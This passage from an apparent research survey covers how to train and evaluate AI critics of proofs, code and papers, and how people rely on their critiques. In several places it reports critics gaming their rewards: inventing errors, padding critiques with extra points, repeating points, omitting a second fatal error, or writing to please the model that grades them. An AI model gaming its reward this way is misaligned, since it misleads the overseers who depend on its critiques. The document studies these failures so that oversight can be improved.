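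### Checking the critique's claims

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found a similar weakness when they trained a critic for mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The critic, which they call a verifier, listed the problems in a proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's:

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

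Suppose an expert gives a proof a score of 0 because its third step is false. A critic that invents an error in the fifth step and also gives the proof a 0 receives the full reward.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of critiques. It checks whether the claimed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's reward became a product:

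reward = format reward × score reward × critique quality

The format reward is 1 if the critique contains the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the invented error might get a quality rating of 0, which would make the whole reward 0. If the researchers had averaged the reward's three parts instead, the critic would still have earned two-thirds of the maximum. Checking that the problems justify the score also discourages trivia, since a misprint doesn't justify giving a proof a score of 0.

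With this reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the critic may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly. Ratings from experts who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

The check can also miss an incomplete critique. If a proof has two fatal errors, either one justifies a score of 0, so the critic can earn the full reward by reporting only one. A critique that reports one error may be enough to reject the proof, but not to repair it.

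Shao and colleagues later used the same idea to label new proofs without experts. They generated many critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier check each critique several times. A critique counted as valid if most checks confirmed it. If enough valid critiques gave the lowest score that the proof had received, that score became its label. A proof with no confirmed problems was labelled 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were left out. By the last two rounds of training, this process had replaced human labelling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. The process relies on the assumption that confirming a claimed error is easier than finding one.

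### Comparing critiques with human ones

A model without special training may be a poor judge of whether a critique is valid. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied models that explain which of two answers is better. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices were based on a flawed critique, as were about 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

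The researchers tried several ways to detect flawed critiques, using 49 examples they had labelled themselves. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly whether a critique was sound, it agreed with their labels 49% of the time. When they had it compare the critique's main points with those in a human critique of the same answers, agreement rose to 86%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but the result resembles the finding on planted bugs, where people also judged critiques more consistently when they had a known flaw to compare them with.

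Wang and colleagues then rewarded critics for making the same main points as people did. The critics soon found ways to exploit this:

- When the reward measured only how many of the human points a critique covered, critics wrote far too many points. Their reward rose, but their results on separate tests got worse.
- When it also counted precision, critics did well at first but, after long training, began repeating the same point. The researchers responded by telling the model that compared the critiques to look for repetition first.

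Even without such tricks, a critic rewarded for agreeing with people gets no credit for finding a real flaw that they missed. Wang and colleagues used human critiques of everyday chatbot answers, which people can usually assess. Human critiques would be less complete on harder work, where AI critics are needed most.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares critiques of proofs with experts' notes to check whether the critic found the first fatal error and whether it raised false alarms. It doesn't count claims about steps after that error as false alarms, which is reasonable because those steps are all in doubt, but this may let a critic add invented errors there without losing reward. The benchmark also uses the same grading instructions to train and test critics, so a high test score may partly reflect learning to satisfy that particular grader.

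Developers can also make critiques easier to check by requiring a fixed form. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) asks the critic to give the exact text at fault, the reason it fails, and the conclusion it undermines for each error it claims in a proof. If a critique claims that a step lacks justification, it must state what remains to be proved. The instructions exclude errors that affect only optional remarks. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears in the proof, but only a capable checker can tell whether the reason is sound. A critic can still invent an error and fill in all three parts.

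### Damaging good critiques on purpose

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, measured the effect of removing particular qualities from training critiques. Trained experts reviewed AI-written descriptions of videos and explained what was wrong and how to fix it. A model then revised the description, and the experts reworked the critique until the revision was accurate. The experts therefore judged each critique by the revision it produced.

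The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage each of these critiques in one of three ways. Suppose a critique reads "the man is wearing black, not white".

- An inaccurate version would be "the man is wearing blue, not white". If the description was already correct, Gemini added a false criticism.
- An incomplete version would leave out a necessary correction.
- An unconstructive version would be "the man is not wearing white", which reports the error without the fix.

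The researchers then trained a small open model on each set and tested it on three tasks: describing videos, telling whether a description was the improved version or the original, and writing critiques. For descriptions and critiques, a higher score means the wording more closely matched human-approved examples.

| Critiques used in training | Descriptions | Telling improved from original | Critiques |
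|---|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques, fully checked | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Expert critiques before the final check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

Inaccuracy did the most harm. The model trained on inaccurate critiques did no better than chance (50%) at telling improved descriptions from originals. Its own descriptions were hardly better than those of a model trained on descriptions alone, which scored 12.0. The final quality check also made a large difference, even though trained experts had written all the critiques.

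The ranking of the three kinds of damage is less certain, because removing a fix may change a critique less than inserting a false claim does. The wording scores may also overstate the loss from unconstructive critiques, since a model trained on critiques without fixes is unlikely to match reference critiques that contain them.

The study measured how well a model learned from critiques, not how well people used them to judge work. Reviewers deciding whether to accept a description may not need a correction, since knowing that the man isn't wearing white is enough to reject the description. A false claim in a critique is likely to harm both people and the model, but a person can check it against the video, whereas the model was trained to reproduce it.

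### How two rewards rank the same critiques

The choice of reward can change which critique scores highest. Suppose `n_lists` has a planted shared-list bug, so it returns `[[]] * n`, and a critic writes three critiques. One reward counts how many of ten revisions by another model pass the tests. The other gives 1 point for describing the planted bug and subtracts half a point for each false claim. The scores are invented.

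| Critique | Revisions that pass | Score for claims |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Use `[[] for _ in range(n)]` instead." | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| B: "`[[]] * n` repeats one list, so appending to one entry changes them all." | 8 of 10 | 1 |
| C: The explanation in B, then "It also returns the wrong number of lists when n is 0. Use `[[] for _ in range(n)]`." | 9 of 10 | 0.5 |

The revision reward ranks A first, then C, then B. Critique A contains the correct line, so the other model only has to copy it. Critique B leaves the model to work out the fix, and two of the model's ten attempts use `[list()] * n`, which still repeats a single list. Critique C supplies the correct line, but one revision also adds a needless special case for n = 0 that fails a test.

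The check on claims reverses the order. Critique A doesn't include an explanation of the bug, so a reviewer who doesn't know about shared lists has no reason to prefer the new line to the old one. Critique C has the right explanation but also a false claim about `[[]] * 0`, which correctly returns an empty list. A reviewer who tests that claim first may dismiss the whole critique.

Shao and colleagues multiplied the parts of their reward, and multiplying the two scores in the same way gives B 8 points, C 4.5 and A none. The combined reward is higher for a critique that is accurate and leads to a fix. But adding the two-line test that lets a reviewer confirm the bug without knowing much Python would not raise it.

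Such tests are simple to reward when the bug was planted, because the developer still has the original program. Software could run the critic's test on both versions and reward the critic if the test fails on the faulty one and passes on the original. A test that appends to the first list and checks that the second is still empty would be rewarded. A test of the false claim about n = 0 would pass on both versions, so it would not be rewarded. A test that fails on both may have exposed a natural bug in the original program, so a person should look at it before the critic loses any reward.

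## Measuring specificity and its effect on human judgment

To find out whether a trained critic helps people, a developer has to measure separately how specific its critiques are, whether they are correct, and whether they improve the reviewer's decisions, because a critique can do well on one measure and badly on another. The complaint that `[[] for _ in range(n)]` repeats one list, so that appending to one entry changes them all, is specific but false. The same complaint about `[[]] * n` is true, but it won't improve the decision of a reviewer who has already spotted the bug.

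### Scoring what a critique specifies

The scorer should first split the critique into single points, because one precise point can sit among several vague ones. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) does this with reviews of research papers, then rates each comment from 0 to 2 on specificity, justification, actionability, tone and whether it proposes a solution. The scheme below uses the same scale for the elements that a reviewer of AI output needs.

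| Element | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | None | A function, section or page | The exact expression or sentence |
| Error type | "This is wrong" | A broad class, such as "logic error" | A particular kind, such as "shared reference" |
| Reason | None | A general principle | How the error arises in this output |
| Consequence | None | "May cause problems" | A named case and its wrong result |
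| Evidence | None | Something the reviewer must find or set up | A test, quotation or calculation ready to check |
| Fix | None | A general direction | The exact change |

The complaint about the repeated list scores 2 for place, error type, reason and consequence. It scores 1 for evidence, because the reviewer has to write the test, and 0 for a fix. It gets the same scores whether the critic applies it to the faulty function or the correct one, as it should, because the scores depend only on what the complaint states.

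The six scores are more useful separately than as a total. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues give their five ratings equal weight in a total, so a courteous tone can make up for a missing justification. Adding up the six elements above could likewise let an exact fix make up for missing evidence, even though a reviewer may be unable to check the fix.

Scorers need examples of what each number means. The five-point actionability scale in *RbtAct* (2026) gives 1 to a remark like "improve experiments" and 5 to a short plan that includes the place in the paper, a test, and the outcome that would settle the issue. Before anyone scores the rest, two people should score the same sample separately and then rewrite any score descriptions they interpreted differently.

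Automatic measures of specificity can favour false comments over accurate ones. The measure in *TreeReview* (2025) gives a comment a higher score the less it resembles other comments on the same paper and comments on other papers. This gives boilerplate a low score, but it also penalises a critic for correctly reporting a common flaw, such as a missing control group, in many papers. An invented flaw that nobody would report anywhere else gets a high score.

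A language model can apply the six-part scheme more cheaply than a person can, but it may confuse specificity with correctness. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two versions of an experiment design, one with a planted flaw. Models sometimes chose the flawed version because it disclosed more detail, even when the detail was the flaw. It is probably safest to score specificity first and correctness in a separate pass, and to show the grader the known flaw only in the correctness pass.

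### Scoring correctness against a reference flaw

To score correctness, the grader compares each element of the point with a reference flaw and marks it right, partly right or wrong. The grader should leave blank any element that the critique omits, because an omission is not an error. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) has a similar rule for comments on papers. When a comment makes no claim, the grader enters an X for actionability and verifiability instead of a low score.

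*MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice flaws in the material a user gives them, and its scoring offers one definition of "partly right". A diagnosis gets 2 points if it identifies the core error, 1 if it is relevant but misses the root cause, and 0 if it is unrelated. On a sample of 180 cases, the benchmark's AI judges agreed with human annotators 78% of the time.

The proposed remedy needs its own score, since a critic can find a real flaw and recommend a bad remedy. For *ActReview* (2026), two annotators separately judged whether a claimed weakness was present in a paper and whether the proposed remedy was scientifically sound. They gave identical scores 81% of the time for the weakness and 76% for the remedy.

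Counting false alarms is harder, because a list of planted flaws doesn't include the flaws that were already there. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) credits a critic once for each planted error and counts every other finding as a false positive, even a correct one. Suppose a critic makes five points about a program with one planted bug. Two describe that bug, one describes a real bug that nobody knew about, and two are invented. Under this rule the critic's precision is 20%, although three of its five points are true. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting only recall, so it doesn't measure false alarms. It is better to have experts judge the points that match no planted flaw, or a random sample if there are too many.

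For a highlight, the scorer can compare the marked words with the words that are actually wrong:

overlap = words in both ÷ words in either

Suppose the faulty phrase is six words long and the critic marks ten words, four of them in the phrase. The phrase and the marked text together cover 12 words, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. The critic marked 67% of the faulty words, and 40% of what it marked was faulty. The last two percentages are both worth reporting, because a critic that highlights the whole document marks 100% of the faulty words.

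Strict overlap scores a mark that misses the error by one word the same as a mark on another page, though a reader could easily find the error from the nearer mark. To allow for near misses, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports both exact matches and matches within three tokens when it compares which token in an answer each model picks as the wrong one. If an error has no single location, the reference should list every acceptable place, including any source passage that the output should have covered.

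### Why preference ratings are a weak substitute

Asking people which of two critiques is better doesn't require a reference flaw, but the answers are unreliable. Saunders and colleagues found that their contractors agreed on such comparisons only about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If one critique in each pair really was better and the contractors made mistakes independently, 75% agreement would mean that each picked the better one about 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75).

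Even that is optimistic, because raters often make the same mistake. If a confident tone impresses all of them, they will agree and all be wrong. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good output may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. Adding raters won't help in that case. McAleese and colleagues note that style also affects preferences, and they planted bugs partly for that reason.

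Ratings of usefulness have a similar weakness. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 174 proposed changes to Python projects, each known to have introduced a particular defect. AI judges rated 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Most of the comments rated useful were reasonable suggestions about something other than the known defect.

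### FindTheFlaws and newer benchmarks

Most tests of oversight methods check whether a judge reaches the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, also check whether the judge has found the real error. They assembled long solutions to hard problems in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, and experts confirmed that each solution was correct or recorded what was wrong with it. A model must label each solution correct or flawed and describe any error it finds. Another model decides whether that description matches the expert's.

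The table gives the best model's results on part of the collection. The two columns use different scales, so a gap between them doesn't measure how much harder it is to name an error.

| Material | Correct or flawed (F score, β = 1) | Named the actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
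| Arguments with the right verdict but the wrong reasons | Not scored | 40% |

The last row is the most relevant to critiques. It covers arguments that have the correct conclusion about whether a program works but the wrong explanation. Human experts matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time. Some of the mismatches reflect disagreement about how to describe a flaw, so a perfect score may be impossible. The newest models tested were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

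Critics perform very differently on newer benchmarks, largely because the benchmarks set different tasks. The best systems tested by Pereira and colleagues found about a third of the known defects. These systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are no longer OpenAI's strongest models. They also had to search whole code changes, where the known defect was only one of the things they might mention.

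In a test by Ebadian and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 5 picked the sounder of two experiment designs in both orders of presentation 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it scored each design without seeing the other, it gave the sounder one the higher score only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who tests a critic on pairs will therefore overestimate how well it judges single outputs.

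*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports much higher scores on hardware design code. The test has 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct module and one buggy one, and a model sees one module at a time. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97.4% of the modules correctly. Across all 12 models, wrongly rejecting correct code was over five times as common as missing a bug. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed under 2% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules, so its low miss rate is weak evidence of its skill.

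Mahmud also checked the reasons given for correct "buggy" verdicts, sorting them into those that named the real defect, those that asserted a defect that wasn't there, and those too vague to judge. Across all models, 94% of the reasons named the real defect. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but explained only 41% correctly, a gap that a benchmark counting only verdicts would not show.

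The output format can also change a score. When Mahmud had models write the reason before the verdict and trace the logic step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Developers should test a critic with the output format they intend to use.

### Measuring the reviewer's decision

None of these scores measures whether a person decides better with the critique. The table below gives invented data for measuring that. One reviewer judges eight programs, reads a critique of each one that alleges a flaw, and then judges the programs again. A program is faulty only if the alleged flaw is real.

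| Program | Alleged flaw | First decision | Final decision | Confidence (1–5) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real | Sound | Faulty | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | Real | Faulty | Faulty | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Real | Sound | Faulty | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | Real | Sound | Sound | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | False | Sound | Faulty | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | False | Sound | Sound | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | False | Sound | Sound | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | False | Faulty | Faulty | 5 | 4 |

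Accuracy can be split by whether the critic was right. The reviewer's final decisions are correct for 3 of the 4 real flaws (75%) and 2 of the 4 false ones (50%). Overall accuracy is 5 out of 8 (62.5%), but that figure also depends on the critic's precision. If 90% of the critic's points were real and the reviewer behaved the same way, overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50% = 72.5%.

The simplest **over-reliance rate** is the share of false points that the reviewer ends up accepting, here 2 of 4 (50%). The **under-reliance rate** is the share of real points that the reviewer rejects, here 1 of 4 (25%). The over-reliance rate includes program 8, but the reviewer had already judged that program faulty, so the critique didn't cause the mistake. Of the 3 false points where the reviewer started out right, the critique misled them on 1.

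Published rates often use other definitions, so comparing studies requires checking their definitions first. Ki and colleagues count over-reliance as any change from a right decision to a wrong one and under-reliance as any wrong decision that stays wrong, and they divide both by all decisions. Applied to this table, their definitions give an over-reliance rate of 12.5% (program 5) and an under-reliance rate of 25% (programs 4 and 8). Program 8 counts as under-reliance even though the reviewer agreed with the critic. This definition of under-reliance made sense for their study, where most of the help contained no verdict to agree with, but it doesn't suit a critic that alleges flaws.

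**Confidence-weighted accuracy.** Ki and colleagues also divide each confidence rating by 5, count it as positive if the decision was right and negative if it was wrong, and take the average:

(4 + 5 + 3 − 3 − 4 + 5 + 4 − 5) ÷ (5 × 8) = 0.225

The maximum score is 1, and the averages in their study ranged from 0.24 for people with highlights to 0.49 for people with the question-and-answer table. The measure penalizes confident mistakes, but a reviewer who has a 60% chance of being right still gets a higher expected score by claiming a confidence of 5 than by reporting a 3. A useful separate check is whether people are right more often when they say they are more confident.

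The reviewer spent 40 minutes and made five correct decisions, so the **time per correct decision** was 8 minutes. This measure can favour careless reviewing. Somebody who accepted all eight critiques after a minute each would be right four times, at 2 minutes per correct decision. The measure is therefore only suitable for comparing kinds of help that lead to similar accuracy.

### A trial of five kinds of help

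None of the experiments so far showed reviewers the same flaws at every level of detail. A trial could do this with five groups of reviewers, all judging the same mix of faulty and sound outputs.

| Group | With a faulty output | With a sound output |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | Nothing |
| Warning | "This is probably wrong" | The same warning |
| Highlight | A mark on the error | A mark on a correct passage |
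| Explanation | The mark and the true reason | The mark and a false reason |
| Evidence | The mark and a test or source that confirms the flaw | The mark and a test or source that does not |

The last three groups see the same marks, so any difference between them comes from the explanation or the evidence. The evidence group's only explanation is a short statement of what to check. For the `n_lists` function, that would be the two-line test without its result.

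The false critiques should be ones that a real critic has produced and experts have rejected. Critiques written by the researchers may be too silly or too clever, and the trial depends heavily on how convincing the false critiques are. Reviewers in every group should know that the critic can be wrong.

Reviewers should decide whether to accept each output, state their confidence and, if they reject it, say what is wrong. Rejecting a flawed output for the wrong reason should count as a correct decision but not as finding the flaw.

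Asking reviewers for a first decision before showing them the critique would let researchers count changes of mind, but it could also change how reviewers treat the critique. If reviewers will see critiques from the start in practice, the trial should also show them from the start and use the unaided group as the baseline. If the trial does ask for two decisions, the unaided group must also judge everything twice. Ki and colleagues had no such group, so part of the improvement they measured could have come from taking a second look.

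### How many judgments the trial needs

Suppose unaided reviewers judge 70% of faulty outputs correctly and the researchers want to detect a rise to 76%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of judgments needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

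The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.76:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 855

The researchers need another 855 for sound outputs, because help that lets people catch more flaws might also make them reject more good work, and the study must be able to detect a loss of the same size.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, which they aren't when one person makes several. A careful reviewer tends to be right on many outputs, so ten judgments from one person tell the researchers less than one judgment from each of ten people. To correct for this, multiply n by

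1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each person judges ten faulty and ten sound outputs and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. Each group then needs about 1,240 judgments of each kind, or 124 people, which makes 620 people for the five groups. Comparing each kind of help with no help also means four chances of a false positive. A strict correction for that raises the total to about 885 people.

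By this standard, most of the experiments on critiques were small. Ki and colleagues collected 360 decisions for each kind of help. Even if those decisions had been independent, that would have been enough to reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more between two kinds of help.

A team with fewer reviewers could compare only explanations and evidence, or look only for large effects, such as a rise from 70% to 82%, which takes about 195 independent judgments per group to detect. The team could also show every reviewer all five kinds of help on different outputs, which removes much of the variation between people. But a reviewer who has seen a good test may start writing their own when they get only a highlight.

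Adding more people to a study doesn't make up for having too few outputs. If everyone judges the same 20 programs, the result may depend on which 20 were chosen. It is better to give each person a different sample from a pool of a few hundred, and to use an analysis that allows for differences between outputs as well as between people.

### How planted flaws, novices and short sessions can mislead

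Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared them on the same 42 hardware designs, and the 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. This may be because each planted bug changed one visible operator or value, while the real bugs came from models writing code that was meant to look right. A model that plants flaws, as in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, may also tend to choose mistakes that other models notice easily.

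Planted bugs can also be harder for people to catch than natural ones. This was true of the bugs that McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant, which were also more severe. But the natural bugs in their collection had all been caught by a rater already, so the collection contained none of the natural bugs that people overlook. Neither kind was a fair sample of the errors an overseer would face, so a trial should include both and report the results for each separately.

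Some planted flaws turn out not to be real flaws. Human validators judged about 86% of the items in *Tampered ML* to be valid. For most of the rejected items, they agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but not that it had made it clearly worse. Mahmud found six "buggy" modules that failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six had accounted for half of the bugs that models seemed to miss. In a trial with people, a reviewer who correctly accepted such an output would be marked wrong, so experts should check every reference flaw before the trial starts.

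Participants in a trial should have roughly the skill and experience of the people who will use the critic. Novices can make a critique look better than it is, as happened with quotations in the DeepMind study, or worse, if they can't understand a test that an expert would run in seconds. If the critic's users vary in skill and experience, the trial needs enough participants of each kind to analyse them separately.

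A single session can't show what happens once reviewers know the critic well. The translation study took a median of 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough to learn what mistakes an AI tends to make. Over weeks, reviewers might learn which of a critic's points to distrust, or they might stop checking because most of its points turn out to be right. The proportion of false critiques also matters. In the trial above, half are false, which would keep most people alert, but reviewers who meet one false point in twenty may behave quite differently. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that few long-term studies had followed reviewers' productivity when companies use such tools in production. A team can start to fill this gap for its own critic by slipping a few outputs with known flaws, and a few known false critiques, into reviewers' ordinary work every week.

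## Reviewer time and fatigue in code review, peer review and medicine

People who read critiques every working day may start to ignore them. Clinicians use the term "alert fatigue" when people respond less to warnings because they have received too many. To measure it, a study has to show that the same people become more likely to ignore equally good warnings as they receive more of them. Most field studies measure something easier, such as how often people act on AI comments, how long reviews take, or what people complain about.

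### Which AI comments programmers act on

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI reviewers that software projects can add to GitHub. They took 4,486 AI comments and 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects, and used language models to judge whether programmers had later changed the code as each comment suggested. Programmers acted on 60% of the human comments. They acted on 19% and 7% of the comments from two AI tools that commented on particular lines, and on 4% and 1% from two that commented on whole files. The researchers also read 30 AI comments that each covered an entire pull request. Only one led to any change, and it named the exact function call to use.

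Programmers also acted more often on comments that contained code. Among AI comments with a specific suggestion, they acted on 23% of those that were mostly code and 4% of those with no code. For human comments, the figures were 90% and 71%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because programmers can copy the code.

These results fit the idea that people act more on comments that are concrete and point to a specific place in the code, but they don't prove it. The most successful tool also gave its model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while the most popular tool asked only for "a brief code review". The underlying model also made a difference. Programmers acted on 5.5% of the most popular tool's specific suggestions when it used GPT-3.5 and 16% when it used GPT-4, though both models are now very old.

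The study measured whether programmers adopted the comments, not whether the comments were correct. A programmer can ignore a correct comment, accept a false one, or make a change they had already planned. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which an AI reviewer asked for a test to check that the first and last timestamps in some data stayed exactly the same. A senior developer rejected this twice, the second time because rounding would make the test fail. The AI then proposed a version that allowed for rounding, and the developer adopted it. The comment led to a change, but only after the developer had spent time explaining why the original suggestion was wrong.

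Reported adoption rates for newer tools vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. Adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. At a company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of AI comments as resolved, but a developer can resolve a comment without adopting the code it proposes. Neither figure measures the share of comments that were correct.

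Sun and colleagues found two patterns that could be signs of fatigue. Programmers acted on 12.8% of the most popular tool's suggestions when they had asked for the review and on 6.8% when it arrived automatically. They also acted on 16% of AI suggestions about code by relative newcomers to a project, but only 3% when the code's author was among the most experienced. People who get a stream of unrequested comments may learn to skip them. But people who ask for a review are probably more willing to act on it, and experienced programmers may make fewer of the mistakes these tools can find. The researchers did not follow individual programmers to see whether they became less responsive.

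### Whether code review gets faster

The evidence on whether AI assistants speed up code review is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review duration by 23%. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, pull requests took longer to close after a company adopted an AI reviewer, and developers reported faulty reviews, irrelevant comments and unnecessary corrections. Both results could be right, because an assistant may save the reviewer time while its comments give the author more to answer.

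*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta of a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and writes a code change to address it. The tool was meant to help the code's authors, but reviewers could also see its changes. Code spent 5.5% longer in review than in the control group. Reviewers spent more time looking at it because they were checking the AI's changes, although nobody had asked them to. In a second trial, the researchers collapsed the changes on reviewers' screens but left them open for authors. The increase fell to 0.4%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

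The AI in this trial wrote fixes for human comments, not critiques. An AI critique that includes a fix could still slow a reviewer in the same way, so a designer could keep the fix hidden until someone has to repair the code.

A faster review may also be less thorough. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes reviews in which a language model typically made two comments. In 75% of these pull requests, human reviewers added a single comment before the review ended. They may have relied on the model to find the problems, or the changes may have been simple enough to need little discussion, and the comment counts don't show which.

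Small surveys record complaints about noise but don't show its effects. At the telecoms company Ericsson, nine expert developers used an AI reviewer in their daily work for fifteen days. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that four of them said it saved time. Four said it sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said its reviews were factually wrong. Irrelevant comments take time to read, but the survey doesn't show whether these developers also went on to miss correct comments.

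### Telling peer reviewers that their comments are vague

The largest randomized trial of AI feedback on criticism took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) built a system that privately alerted reviewers when their comments on a paper were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. About half of the conference's 44,831 reviews were randomly selected as eligible for feedback, and 18,946 received it.

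Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% edited their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% excludes eligible reviews that received no feedback, either because the system rated them good enough or because it failed to produce acceptable feedback. Even if no one had edited those reviews, the rate for the whole eligible group would have been about 22%, so the feedback clearly prompted edits.

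In one example, a reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system replied that the paper already gave results for Llama 2-7B and asked what else the reviewer wanted to know. This feedback gave the reviewer a specific place to look. The reviewer then changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which the paper had not answered.

Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The system suggested two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The comment became more specific, but the added thinking came from the AI. Thakkar and colleagues count both cases as feedback that reviewers incorporated.

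Two AI researchers compared 100 edited reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the edited version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews that incorporated more than 60% of the feedback, so the result applies to reviewers who take most of the advice. It does not show that the reviews became more accurate or that the conference made better decisions. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between papers with and without eligible reviews.

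According to an AI model's count, reviewers incorporated 17.7% of all the feedback. Most reviewers received three or four points. Among those who edited their reviews, reviewers who received fewer points incorporated a larger share of them. Long lists may discourage reviewers, but the reviewers who received them had probably written worse reviews and may have been less willing to revise them. To test the effect of length, a conference would have to randomly vary the number of points given on reviews of similar quality.

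Thakkar and colleagues tried to filter out unhelpful feedback before reviewers saw it. One model in their system deleted superficial feedback, and other checks blocked feedback that only repeated what the reviewer had written. The system could flag a reviewer's misunderstanding of the paper only if it could quote the passage that proved it. As a result, it rarely flagged misunderstandings, so some reviewers probably kept mistaken criticisms that a less cautious system would have questioned.

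### AI reviews of conference papers

AAAI-26, another AI conference, gave reviewers a complete AI critique of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. A system based on GPT-5 wrote these critiques, which were clearly labelled and included no score or recommendation. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them.

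Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a five-point scale, the AI's largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also valued its suggestions for improving the research and its presentation. But they thought the AI was more likely than human reviewers to overemphasise minor issues and somewhat more likely to make technical errors.

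In their written comments, people most often praised the AI for turning criticisms into revisions that authors could carry out. They most often complained that it judged novelty and importance badly. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length that added to their workload, and factual errors and misreadings. Some of the errors involved equations and tables, even though the designers had seen this problem in early tests and had given the model a text version of each paper as well as the PDF. Among 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews, the designers found no invented references and only one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

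Of all respondents, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the reviewers and senior researchers said that the AI had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. A review can help authors revise a paper without changing anyone's decision. The survey did not test whether the decisions that changed became more accurate. Respondents were volunteers, who may have had stronger opinions than people who did not respond.

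Biswas and colleagues tested the system's recall separately by planting 783 errors in published papers. The system reported 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The stage that looked for errors about a paper's significance found 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%, because the system dropped some correct findings when it condensed its notes into one review. The test did not count false alarms, so it can't show how much reviewers had to check for each real error.

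### Forty-five scientists check AI criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI agents, which could make at most five criticisms per paper. A criticism was "fully positive" if the scientist judged it correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence.

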